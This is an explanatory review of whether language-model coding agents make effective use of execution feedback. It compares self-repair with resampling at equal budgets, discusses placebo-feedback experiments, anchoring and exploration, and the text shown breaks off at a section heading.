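# Do language-model agents make effective use of execution feedback and exploration?

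## What it means to use feedback, and how a study can tell

A large language model responds to a prompt by writing text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A language-model agent is such a model plus a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. For a coding agent, these results are mostly execution feedback: test results, error messages, stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to an error) and program output. An agent that eventually solves its task after receiving this feedback may have learned from its mistakes, or it may have succeeded only because it had several tries. Only some kinds of experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

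### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the "harness" and which is also called a "scaffold", sends the model a prompt. The model either gives its final answer or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a response contains no tool calls. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for bug fixing in four steps: inspect the code, propose a patch, run the tests and revise.

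Suppose the task is a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if the list has no such value. The model writes:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

A test calls the function on `[5, 5, 3]`. The right answer is 3, but the function returns 5, because the duplicate takes second place in the sorted list. The scaffold reports the input, the expected value and the observed value. The model changes `sorted(xs)` to `sorted(set(xs))`, which drops duplicates, and the test passes. The program is still wrong, because it crashes with an index error on `[7]`, where it should return `None`. If none of the tests available to the agent covers that case, the loop ends with a faulty program that passes every available test.

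For this reason, many evaluations keep two sets of tests: public tests, whose results the agent may see while it works, and private tests, which decide whether it succeeded. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to use execution feedback, gives two reasons for the split. A model that has seen the expected outputs could copy them into its next answer, and running a full test suite after every attempt may take a lot of computing. By contrast, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole test suite during repair, so any program that passes at that stage has also solved the task.

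The same paper divides self-repair into four stages: the model writes a program, the tests run, a model explains in words what went wrong, and a model writes a corrected program from the old one, the error message and the explanation. The alternative is resampling, in which the model receives the original prompt again with no trace of the failed attempt. According to *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), repair uses its budget to refine one program, while resampling uses it to generate new ones. Resampling still uses the tests to decide when to stop, but it discards the failed program and everything the tests reported beyond the fact that it failed.

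An ordinary agent does not resample, or start afresh, unless its scaffold is built to do so. Bolin notes that in Codex each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so earlier attempts stay in the context until the conversation grows too long and the software condenses it.

### Three reasons why a second attempt may succeed

The simplest reason is that the second attempt is another random draw. A model usually picks each token at random, so the same prompt can yield different programs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In the example above, a second draw from the original prompt might contain `set(xs)` by luck.

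A model in a repair loop also sees its old program. This may help, because most of the code may be sound and need only a small change, or because the model may catch a mistake on rereading, such as having overlooked the word "distinct". It may also hurt through anchoring, the tendency to produce a near copy of an earlier attempt in the prompt.

Finally, the feedback may contain information the model can use. For example, a report that `[5, 5, 3]` should give 3 but gave 5 suggests that the code mishandles duplicates.

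An agent uses feedback effectively when its gain is due to this last cause, meaning that the information in the feedback makes it do better than it would have done with another draw and another look at its old program. The definition concerns results, so if a model discusses an error message at length but submits a program no better than the one it would have written without the message, it has not used the message effectively.

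### What another draw is worth

The standard measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. If a single draw succeeds with probability p and the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

How much repetition helps depends heavily on p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its benchmark with three tasks for which the model's probability of success in one draw is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten draws raise the probability of at least one success to almost 1 on the easiest task, about 0.84 on the middle one and about 0.05 on the hardest.

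Now suppose there are 100 tasks. Each draw has a 0.8 chance of success on 50 of them and a 0.1 chance on the other 50. On average, the first attempt solves 40 of the easier tasks and 5 of the harder ones, which leaves 10 easier and 45 harder tasks unsolved. One fresh draw on each of these solves another 8 easier and 4.5 harder tasks on average, raising the total from 45 to 57.5.

Suppose a repair loop, allowed one repair per failed task, scores 55. That is 10 points higher than a single attempt but 2.5 points lower than resampling. A paper that reports only the first comparison will present the loop as a success.

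The overall success rate of 45% in this example is easy to misuse in two ways. Putting it directly into the formula gives 1 − 0.55², or about 0.70, but the true figure is 0.575, because the formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. The 45% is also an unfair baseline for the second attempt, because the tasks that remain after a first failure are mostly hard ones. A fresh draw solves only 12.5 of those 55 tasks, or 23%, and the repair loop solved 10, or 18%. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a study of models that write programs for simulated robots, reports recovery@k, the share of initial failures that the agent solves within k retries. This is a good measure, but it is not comparable with a pass@k computed over all tasks, because it covers only the tasks that failed at first.

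The baseline that a feedback loop has to beat also rises with the number of attempts. Five independent draws per task would solve about 70 of the 100 tasks, and ten would solve about 83, so a loop that gets five attempts has to solve more than about 70.

In practice, researchers have to estimate p. Chen and colleagues warn against putting an estimate from a few draws into the formula, because the result is biased. If p is 0.5 and one estimates it from two draws, the estimate of pass@2 is 0, 0.75 or 1, and averages 0.625, while the true value is 0.75. They instead draw n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections of the n programs that contain no correct program.

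*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the pass@k estimator assumes independent draws from the same prompt. Successive repairs break that assumption because each one depends on the program before it. The estimator can therefore supply the resampling baseline, but measuring what a repair loop achieves requires running it.

Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k measures success when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k programs. When private tests decide the outcome, an agent that sees only public tests may pick a program that passes those but fails the private ones. A fair comparison therefore has to apply the same selection rule to repaired and resampled programs.

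### Which comparison isolates which cause

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, sets up conditions that take the repair prompt apart. In the resampling condition, the model gets the original instruction and nothing else. In the placebo condition it also gets its failed program and a notice, free of any detail, that the program was incorrect. In the feedback condition the actual test output replaces the notice. Each cause then has its own comparison:

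| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Resampling against a single attempt | The value of another draw |
| Placebo against resampling | The effect of seeing the old program |
| Feedback against placebo | The value of the information in the feedback |
| Feedback against resampling | The net effect of repair, with the old program and the information lumped together |

Effective use of feedback, as defined above, is the difference between the results with feedback and with a placebo, so it does not depend on whether a repair loop beats resampling. In the example of the 100 tasks, suppose that a placebo loop ends at 52. Seeing the old program has then lowered the result by 5.5 points compared with resampling, and the information in the feedback has raised it by 3. The agent used the feedback effectively, but resampling would still have done better. If placebo and feedback both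 ended at 60 instead, repair would beat resampling, but none of the gain would come from the feedback.

A good placebo is hard to make because real feedback differs from an empty notice in length and layout as well as in content. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) controls for part of this difference by putting the same number of generic bullet points into the same template, next to the same failed program, but exact length and vocabulary still differ. Gehring and colleagues instead show the model the test output of a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. This output looks like real feedback but can mislead the model, so a drop in performance may partly reflect harm from the false message as well as the loss of the true one.

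Aphale and Singh point out that some feedback contains advice that would help any attempt at the task, such as an instruction to grasp an object before lifting it. A loop with that advice can outperform one with an empty placebo even if the model learns nothing about its own failure. They therefore also test feedback from other failed runs, and fixed guidance that the model receives from the first attempt. If either works as well as feedback on the model's own failure, the gain probably comes from the general advice.

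Studies also need to define the budget carefully, because a repair loop can beat independent sampling under one measure and lose under another. Olausson and colleagues count programs, so they compare ten initial programs and one repair of each with twenty independent draws. İşcan gives each condition the same allowance of generated output but does not equalise prompt length, and repair prompts are longer than fresh ones. Others fix the total number of tokens.

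Temperature can also confound a comparison. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, and Verma points out that resampling then returns the same program every time, which makes it useless as a control. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares repair at temperature zero with resampling at 0.8. That may help someone decide how to use a budget, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the temperature also differs.

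### Exploration and exploitation

Besides using the feedback it is given, an agent must often decide what to try next, and that choice determines what it will find out. It can exploit, by acting on the best option known so far, or explore, by trying something less certain to learn from the result. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) applies this distinction to code, treating refining the current solution as exploitation and proposing a new one as exploration.

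Researchers usually study the trade-off with bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The agent must try each arm enough times to estimate its average reward, but each trial of a poor arm forgoes the higher reward of a better one. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat each failed program as an arm and each attempt to repair it as a trial of that arm. Their rule estimates the chance that the next repair succeeds as (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N), where h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed repairs so far and C is a constant that sets the weight of the tests. The estimate starts higher for programs that pass more tests and falls with every failed repair. With C at 10, a program that passes 90%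 of the tests starts at 0.83 and one that passes 60% starts at 0.58. After six failed repairs, the first program's estimate drops to 0.56, which is below the second program's if no repair of the second has been tried. The rule adds some randomness around these estimates, so it never permanently rules out a program.

In that system the scaffold does the exploring and the model only writes repairs. In-context exploration is more demanding because the model itself must choose actions for the information they provide, using only the history in its prompt and without further training.

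### The kinds of evidence

No single design answers the whole question. Seven kinds of study bear on it:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-budget comparison | Whether repair beats fresh draws at the same cost | Which part of the repair prompt made the difference |
| Placebo feedback | Whether the content of the message matters | Whether repair is worth its cost, unless the study also resamples |
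| Interactive benchmark | How often an agent succeeds when it can act and observe | Whether independent attempts would have done as well |
| Restricted execution | What running code adds for a given agent | Whether the agent misused the results or had little to learn from them |
| Logs of agent runs | What the agent did after each result | What it would have done after a different result |
| Bandit tasks | Whether choices follow the evidence, in a setting where the experimenter knows the best arm | How the same model explores a large codebase |
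| Training experiments | Whether a model can learn to use feedback | Whether models without that training do so |

Studies that restrict execution should change only the agent's access to it. Lin and colleagues keep each agent's scaffold and model fixed and either ban it from running the project's code, allow a small number of test runs, or set no limit. They contrast this with Agentless, an earlier system that follows a fixed sequence of steps. Agentless removes both the many-turn loop and iterative execution, so its results can't be used to isolate the effect of execution.

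Logs cover far more runs than most experiments can, but they record behaviour without a control. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sort the recorded actions into searches, reads, edits and test runs, and limit their claims to this observable workflow rather than internal reasoning. An agent that edits a file straight after a failed test may be responding to the failure, or it may have been about to edit the file anyway. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) therefore calls for intervention studies alongside such analyses. Bandit logs are easier to interpret because the experimenter knows which arm is best. The experimenter can identify a greedy policy, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, or a suffix failure, in which the agent never picks the best arm again after some round.

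In training experiments, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, can raise a repair loop's final score simply by improving the first program the model writes. To attribute the gain to feedback, a study must also test the trained model with uninformative feedback, as Gehring and colleagues do with unrelated test output.

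## Repairing a program compared with sampling a new one

In the spring of 2023, two papers reported that language models could gain ten points or more on coding benchmarks by running their programs and trying again. The main result in both papers compared several attempts with a single attempt. Later studies that compared repair with sampling new programs on the same budget found much smaller gains, and sometimes losses.

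### Self-Debugging and Reflexion

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debugging, a loop that needs no extra training. The prompt contains a few worked examples of debugging. The model writes a program, the scaffold runs it, and the model explains the code line by line, as some programmers do with a rubber duck to find bugs. The explanation and any test results go back into the prompt, and the model writes a new version. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct, or after ten rounds.

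The baseline was the model's first program. In translating C++ functions into Python, the share of problems solved rose from 80.4% to 92.5% for Codex (an early OpenAI code model) and from 77.3% to 90.4% for GPT-4. The paper also varied the feedback the model received about its failure. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the translation task and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

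| Task and model | First program | Told only that the program is wrong | Also given the test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| Translation, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

In three of the four rows, a bare notice of failure produced most of the gain. The notice depends on execution, because the tests decide which programs get another try, but it contains nothing about the error. The exception is GPT-4 on translation, where the notice added 3.6 points and the test results added another 7.9. The prompts already contained the visible tests, so the only new information the test results could add was what the faulty program had done.

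Xinyun Chen and colleagues compared Self-Debugging with sampling more programs, and Self-Debugging did very well. On Spider, a benchmark of database questions, debugging a single Codex program matched the accuracy of 16 samples. But Spider supplies no tests, so the baseline chose the most common output among its samples, and a correct program was rejected if a wrong output was more common. Extra samples therefore help less than pass@k would suggest. The translation task is a fairer comparison because its ten tests can filter the samples. On that task, debugging one program beat five samples and came close to ten, and most of the improvement came in the first round.

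That is a real advantage for repair, even though the comparison doesn't count the work of writing explanations. The task probably accounts for part of it. More than 30% of the successful fixes on translation dealt with differences between the two programming languages, and most successful fixes started from code that was already very close to correct. Repair is best suited to a program with one small, visible fault, because sampling a new one discards the parts that were already correct.

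After each failed attempt in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold includes the most recent one to three reflections in the prompt for the next attempt. For coding tasks, the model also writes up to six tests per problem, which the loop uses instead of the benchmark's tests.

With Reflexion, GPT-4 scored 91.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, against 80.1% for a single GPT-4 program. The paper reports both as pass@1 because the system submits one program and has no access to the benchmark's tests. That describes the submission correctly but doesn't account for the extra computation, since Reflexion may write several programs, a set of tests and a reflection after each failure before it submits anything.

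On the Python version of MBPP, Reflexion solved 77.1% of problems, while sampling a single program solved 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to the tests the model wrote for itself. Of the programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop stops as soon as its tests pass, so it never repairs these incorrect programs.

They also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method solved 68%. A version without tests solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. A version that ran tests but skipped the written reflection solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. Each gap is only four problems, so I would not rely on them, but the last result matches what later work found about explanations.

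The closest thing to a resampling baseline in *Reflexion* is in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks rather than coding problems. The baseline agent could also reset the environment and start again, but without reflections. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, whereas the agent with reflections kept improving over twelve and completed 130 of 134 tasks. In WebShop, where the agent searches for products on a shopping site, reflections brought no significant gain, and Shinn and colleagues ended the runs after four trials. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration.

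### Self-criticism and external signals

Both loops combine a model's opinion of its own work with a signal from outside. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using maths and general-knowledge questions. They asked a model to answer, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. In one version, they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model only revised wrong answers. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

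Revising with the answer key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% without it. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 gained 14 points with the key and lost 34 without it. The models could not reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and on GSM8K GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct answer to an incorrect one than to fix an incorrect one.

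If an answer key determines when a model stops revising, the model keeps every correct answer and gets another try at every wrong one, so even random guessing would improve. Huang and colleagues point out that the reasoning results in *Reflexion* relied on such a key. They also found two other ways a comparison can make self-correction look better than it is.

The first problem is unequal compute. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2%. The second problem is a poor initial prompt. In an earlier study of sentence writing, self-correction raised a model's coverage of the required words from 44% to 67%, but the original prompt had not clearly said that every word must appear. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt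 reached 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

None of this rules out learning from tests. Huang and colleagues treat unit tests as a valid external signal and cite Self-Debugging as a case where one helps. The Self-Debugging paper's results support this. When the models had to judge their code without running tests, GPT-3.5 gained nothing on the translation task and GPT-4 gained about one point. GPT-4 gained 3.6 points on MBPP, so reviewing code without tests helped somewhat, but far less than reviewing it with tests.

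*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost every new system it covers bases its criticism on an external signal such as execution, and that papers on self-correction without such a signal have become rare.

For code, though, a test suite gives details about a failure and also determines when to stop, as the answer key did. Resampling also benefits from knowing when to stop, so a repair loop has to be compared with new samples checked against the same tests.

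### The repair tree

Olausson and colleagues designed their experiment to compare repairing a program with sampling a new one. They arrange the work on each task as a "repair tree" with the task description at the root. The model independently samples n_p initial programs from the description. If none passes the tests, it writes explanations of each failure, and from each explanation it writes one or more repaired programs. When the same model explains and repairs, it writes an explanation and a repaired program in a single response, so one parameter, n_fr, sets the number of repairs per initial program. The tree succeeds if any program in it passes every test.

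A full tree contains

n_p + n_p × n_fr

programs, and the baseline is pass@k with k set to this total. Two initial programs with ten repairs each, for instance, make 22 programs and compete with pass@22.

The count leaves out explanations, which favours repair. Olausson and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the analysis with the total number of generated tokens as the budget. The overall trends held. In a variant that works through one program at a time, as a user of a chat assistant might, repair looked somewhat less useful than before.

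The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on HumanEval and on 300 programming challenges from APPS (60 introductory, 180 interview-level and 60 from competitions). Running thousands of separate trees would have taken too much computation, so they generated one very large tree per task, starting from 50 initial programs, and drew 1,000 smaller trees from it for each setting. This reuses the same programs many times, but the trees in the reported settings are much smaller than the stored ones, which limits the distortion.

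On APPS, GPT-4 succeeded 1.05 times as often with ten initial programs and one repair of each as with 20 new programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it succeeded 0.97 times as often as with 22 new programs. In the best of all the settings, repair succeeded 1.08 times as often as sampling only new programs.

The two budgets are nearly the same, so the difference comes from how they are divided between initial programs and repairs. If both initial programs take a wrong approach, twenty repairs may improve them only slightly. Ten initial programs are more likely to include one that is nearly right, and a single repair may then be enough. Across all the models, adding initial programs improved the result relative to the baseline, while adding repairs to each program helped little and often hurt at small budgets.

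The other models gained less consistently. On APPS, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama mostly matched or trailed their baselines. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5, which was already near the maximum score, gained up to 3%. GPT-3.5 also gained up to 34% on the competition tasks in APPS, but from a very low base, since only 1.5% of its repairs on those tasks passed.

Olausson and colleagues could not predict from a task's difficulty whether repair would work better than sampling a new program. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory tasks and about 9% of the time on the others. But new samples are also more likely to pass on easy tasks, so small differences determine which method does better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 benefited more from repair on harder tasks, while Code Llama benefited less.

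### Why diagnosis looks like the bottleneck

A repair can fail because the model does not understand what is wrong, or because it understands but cannot write the correct code. To separate these causes, Olausson and colleagues used the same model to write the code but changed the source of the error explanations.

When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's failures on APPS, the share of GPT-3.5's repairs that passed rose from 4.7% to 11.5%. On HumanEval, Code Llama's rate rose from 9.1% with its own explanations to 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. At every budget, repair with a stronger model's explanations beat both ordinary self-repair and sampling new programs from the weaker model. This is good evidence that the weaker models struggle to explain their failures, but it is less useful for deciding how to spend a budget, because anyone who can use GPT-4 to explain a failure can also use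 it to write the program.

No stronger model was available to explain GPT-4's errors, so the researchers recruited 15 graduate students and one professional engineer. The recruits explained 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written for 20 APPS tasks, and each program received two human explanations. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations of its own for each program, then generated 25 repairs from every explanation. The pass rate was 52.6% for repairs based on human explanations and 33.3% for those based on GPT-4's own.

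| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The task, the failing program and the model writing the repair were the same whether the explanation of the bug came from GPT-4 or a person. For one introductory program, none of the 50 repairs based on GPT-4's explanations passed, while all 50 based on human explanations did. GPT-4 could write the fix but had failed to work out what it should be.

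A case from the paper's appendix shows how this happens. The task is to count votes and name the candidate with the most. GPT-4's program wrongly required the winner to have more than half of all votes. In the failing test, the leading candidate had four of the eleven votes, and the error report listed her name as the expected output. GPT-4 explained that the program should accept a candidate with at least half of the votes, instead of strictly more than half. Four out of eleven fails that condition too, so the suggested repair would have failed the same test. GPT-4 missed this even though the error report contained enough information to show it.

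Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People admitted uncertainty in seven cases and GPT-4 in none. Only two of the human explanations contained explicit Python or pseudocode, so their advantage did not come from giving away the answer.

People suggested large changes, such as a different algorithm, slightly more often than GPT-4 did (23 explanations against 18), so some of the benefit of human feedback may come from knowing how to solve the problem rather than from diagnosing the error better. The participants had also seen two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own. Most of the tasks were easy, with 14 of the 20 at the introductory level. On competition tasks, about 85% of the repairs failed even with human help, which suggests that writing the code, or explaining the fault well enough, was still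 a serious obstacle.

With those limits, the finding explains the earlier results. The version of Reflexion that ran tests but wrote no reflection gained nothing, and Self-Debugging did best where faults were small and the tests exposed them clearly. A test report shows that an output is wrong, but the model must still infer which line is faulty or which sentence in the task description it misread, and the models of 2023 often got this wrong.

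### Repair on competition problems

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, harder problems and larger budgets in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024). Unlike Olausson and colleagues, they used the private tests only to judge submissions.

Comparing repair with resampling requires a measure that counts programs and submissions separately. One such measure is pass n@k, the probability that at least one of n submissions is correct when the model may write k programs in all. Results on public tests determine which programs are submitted. In the 1@3 setting, the model writes up to three programs and submits one. Resampling draws the three independently, while repair uses them for one attempt and up to two corrections.

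Whether more repair turns help depends on the measure. As Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, more turns, its pass@10 kept rising, because pass@10 counts each repair sequence as one sample, however long it is. But when they capped the total at 100 programs and ten submissions, sequences of at most three turns gave the best result.

They also added reasoning prompts, which ask the model to think about the problem in words before it writes code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model writes three programs and submits one.

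| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Repair | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Fresh draws with reasoning prompts | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Repair with reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Without reasoning prompts, repair scored 4.5 points lower than sampling a new program for GPT-4o and a little over two points higher for the Llama models. With reasoning prompts for both methods, repair scored higher for all three models, by about 2.5 points for two and 8.3 for the largest. The low temperature of 0.2 may have favored repair here, because it makes new samples resemble each other.

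At a temperature of 1.0 and with more programs, most of that lead disappeared. With a budget of 30 programs and ten submissions on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B solved 42.3% by sampling new programs and 43.8% with repair. Reasoning prompts raised these figures to 47.8% and 48.4%. The paper's headline gain of up to ten points comes from comparing repair with reasoning prompts to new samples without them. For this model at this budget, the reasoning prompts account for 5.5 points and the repair turns for 0.6, about one problem in a test set of 165.

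The older Llama 3.0 70B shows the same pattern. With reasoning prompts, it scored 26.0% by sampling new programs and 26.5% by repair. For the two smallest models, which have 8 billion parameters each, plain repair did slightly worse than sampling new programs in the 1@3 setting.

Zheng and colleagues also compared several kinds of feedback, from a bare pass or fail to a debugger's record of intermediate values. More detail did not always help, which they attribute to a loss of diversity. With detailed feedback, the programs became more alike, and at large budgets the chance of finding a correct one fell. A precise error message tends to anchor the model to its current program, which is useful only if that program is worth repairing.

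### When to stop, and which program to repair

The studies agree that repair helps mostly in the first few rounds, if it helps much at all. Self-Debugging allowed ten rounds, but successful runs mostly ended within three, and on Spider, rounds after the first changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Zheng and colleagues found that three turns worked best. Olausson and colleagues found that one repair per program was generally best, although their extra repairs all started from the same failed program and did not build on each other.

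The success rate of fresh draws on the remaining tasks falls from one draw to the next, simply because the easy tasks are solved first. In the previous section's example of 100 tasks, the second fresh draw solves 23% of the tasks that remain and the third only 13%. A falling success rate during a debugging session is therefore not enough to show that models get worse at debugging as the session goes on. To show that, a study has to compare each round of repair with a fresh draw on the same unsolved tasks.

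An early plateau also raises the question of what to do with the remaining budget. Olausson and colleagues fixed the shape of each tree in advance, so a hopeless program got as many repairs as a promising one. The rule of Tang, Hu and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, lets the results decide. It uses a method called Thompson sampling. For each failed program, the rule keeps a probability distribution over the chance that the next repair will succeed, specifically a Beta distribution with parameters

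1 + Ch and 1 + C(1 − h) + N,

with h (the share of tests passed), N (the number of failed repairs) and C (the weight of the tests) as before. The mean of this distribution is the estimate given earlier. The rule draws one random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. Every failed repair adds a new program to the pool.

In the earlier example of two programs that pass 90% and 60% of their tests, the weaker one is at first chosen about 7% of the time. After six failed repairs of the stronger one, this rises to about 56%. The scaffold thus shifts gradually from the stronger program to the weaker one, with no fixed limit on repairs per program. However, the rule depends on passed tests indicating that a program is close to correct. A program built on the wrong algorithm may pass most of its tests and still need a complete rewrite, in which case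 the scaffold wastes several repairs on it before its estimate falls far enough to make another choice likely.

All of these results may be out of date. The two main equal-budget studies, by Olausson and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, used models released in 2023 and 2024. None was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model can trace its code step by step and revise it several times within a single response, so a new sample may already include some of the repair that earlier models needed a separate loop to do. That would make resampling a stronger baseline, but better reasoning should also help models diagnose their errors, which was the weak point of repair in 2023. The older results don't show which effect is larger. Higher benchmark scores don't show this either, because new samples and repairs have tended to improve together.

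## Experiments that withhold, blank out or falsify the feedback

When repair and resampling solve about the same number of tasks, the harm from showing the model its old program may be cancelling out the benefit of showing it the test results. In 2026, two researchers separated these effects in small code models by replacing the test results with a placebo. Other researchers have varied the quality of the feedback, sometimes with much larger models.

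### Four kinds of retry

Verma tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of code models, at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were the 378 exercises in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model first wrote one program per task at temperature zero. If the program failed, the model got up to eight retries at temperature 0.8.

Verma added a fourth condition to the resampling, placebo and feedback conditions described earlier. In this one, the model also had to explain the failure in prose before rewriting the program. The feedback was a failing input with the expected and observed values. Every condition started from the same first programs, so any difference in the final score comes from the retries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

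| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and empty notice (placebo) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Comparing test output only with a single attempt makes it look more useful than it is. Test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but the placebo raised it by the same amount, and resampling raised it by 18.3. The placebo scored 6.1 points below resampling for the 1.5B model and 6.9 points below for the 3B model, and these gaps are too large to put down to chance. For the 7B model, the gap was under two points and could easily be chance.

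The gains from real test output over the placebo were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, but none was statistically significant. Verma therefore could not show effective use of feedback, as defined earlier, at any size.

If anything, the scoring favoured feedback, because the failing inputs came from the same tests that decided success, so a model could have copied the expected values into its program. Resampling did better or about as well without that opportunity.

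Resampling used the fewest tokens. Across all its retries, the 1.5B model wrote 63,000 tokens when resampling, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with written diagnoses. The 7B model solved three more tasks with diagnoses than with resampling, but wrote 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so when the prompt contains a program, the model is likely to write a close copy of it. The retry then tends to keep the same algorithm and the same misreading of the task, while a new sample generated from scratch might avoid both.

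Verma measured how much of the code in each attempt matched the attempt before it. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of retries were near-identical (more than 95% similar), compared with 2–14% with resampling.

A correct revision can be very similar to the old program. In the example from the first section, changing `sorted(xs)` to `sorted(set(xs))` was the right response to the failed test, and it left the program about 95% similar to the old one. The copying matters because it goes with lower success rates. Of the three conditions that show the old program, the one with written diagnoses produced the fewest near copies, and it scored highest at 3B and 7B and tied at 1.5B.

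Another possible explanation is that small models cope badly with long prompts. Verma checked this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, and the success rate hardly changed. But the examples were correct programs and the check covered only first attempts, so it does not show how a wrong program from another source would affect a retry.

The main runs also used weights rounded to about four bits each, so the models would fit on a small graphics card. With 16-bit weights, the 1.5B model gave nearly the same results. Two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, also did worse when they saw their failed programs.

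Across these six configurations, seeing the old program hurt less when the model's first attempts were better. The penalty was 13.8 points for the model with the weakest first attempts and 1.9 for the one with the strongest, and the correlation was 0.96. Verma's explanation is that all the models tend to stay about equally close to the old program, but a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

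Part of that correlation is arithmetic, however. Retries happen only after a failure, and a better model fails less often, so it has fewer tasks to lose. Dividing by the number of tasks that failed at first removes this effect:

| Model | First attempts correct | Lost by showing the old program (share of failed tasks) | Gained by test output over placebo (share of failed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
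| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, 16-bit | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen 1.5B, 4-bit | 57% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen 3B | 60% | 17% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 61% | 11% | 3–4% |
| Qwen 7B | 71% | 6% | 3% |

The share lost barely changes across the first four rows, although the success rate of first attempts ranges from 20% to 60%. The share lost falls only for the two largest models. This is some evidence that a better failed program does less harm, but it comes from just two models, one of which lost only seven tasks in total.

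### A placebo of the same shape

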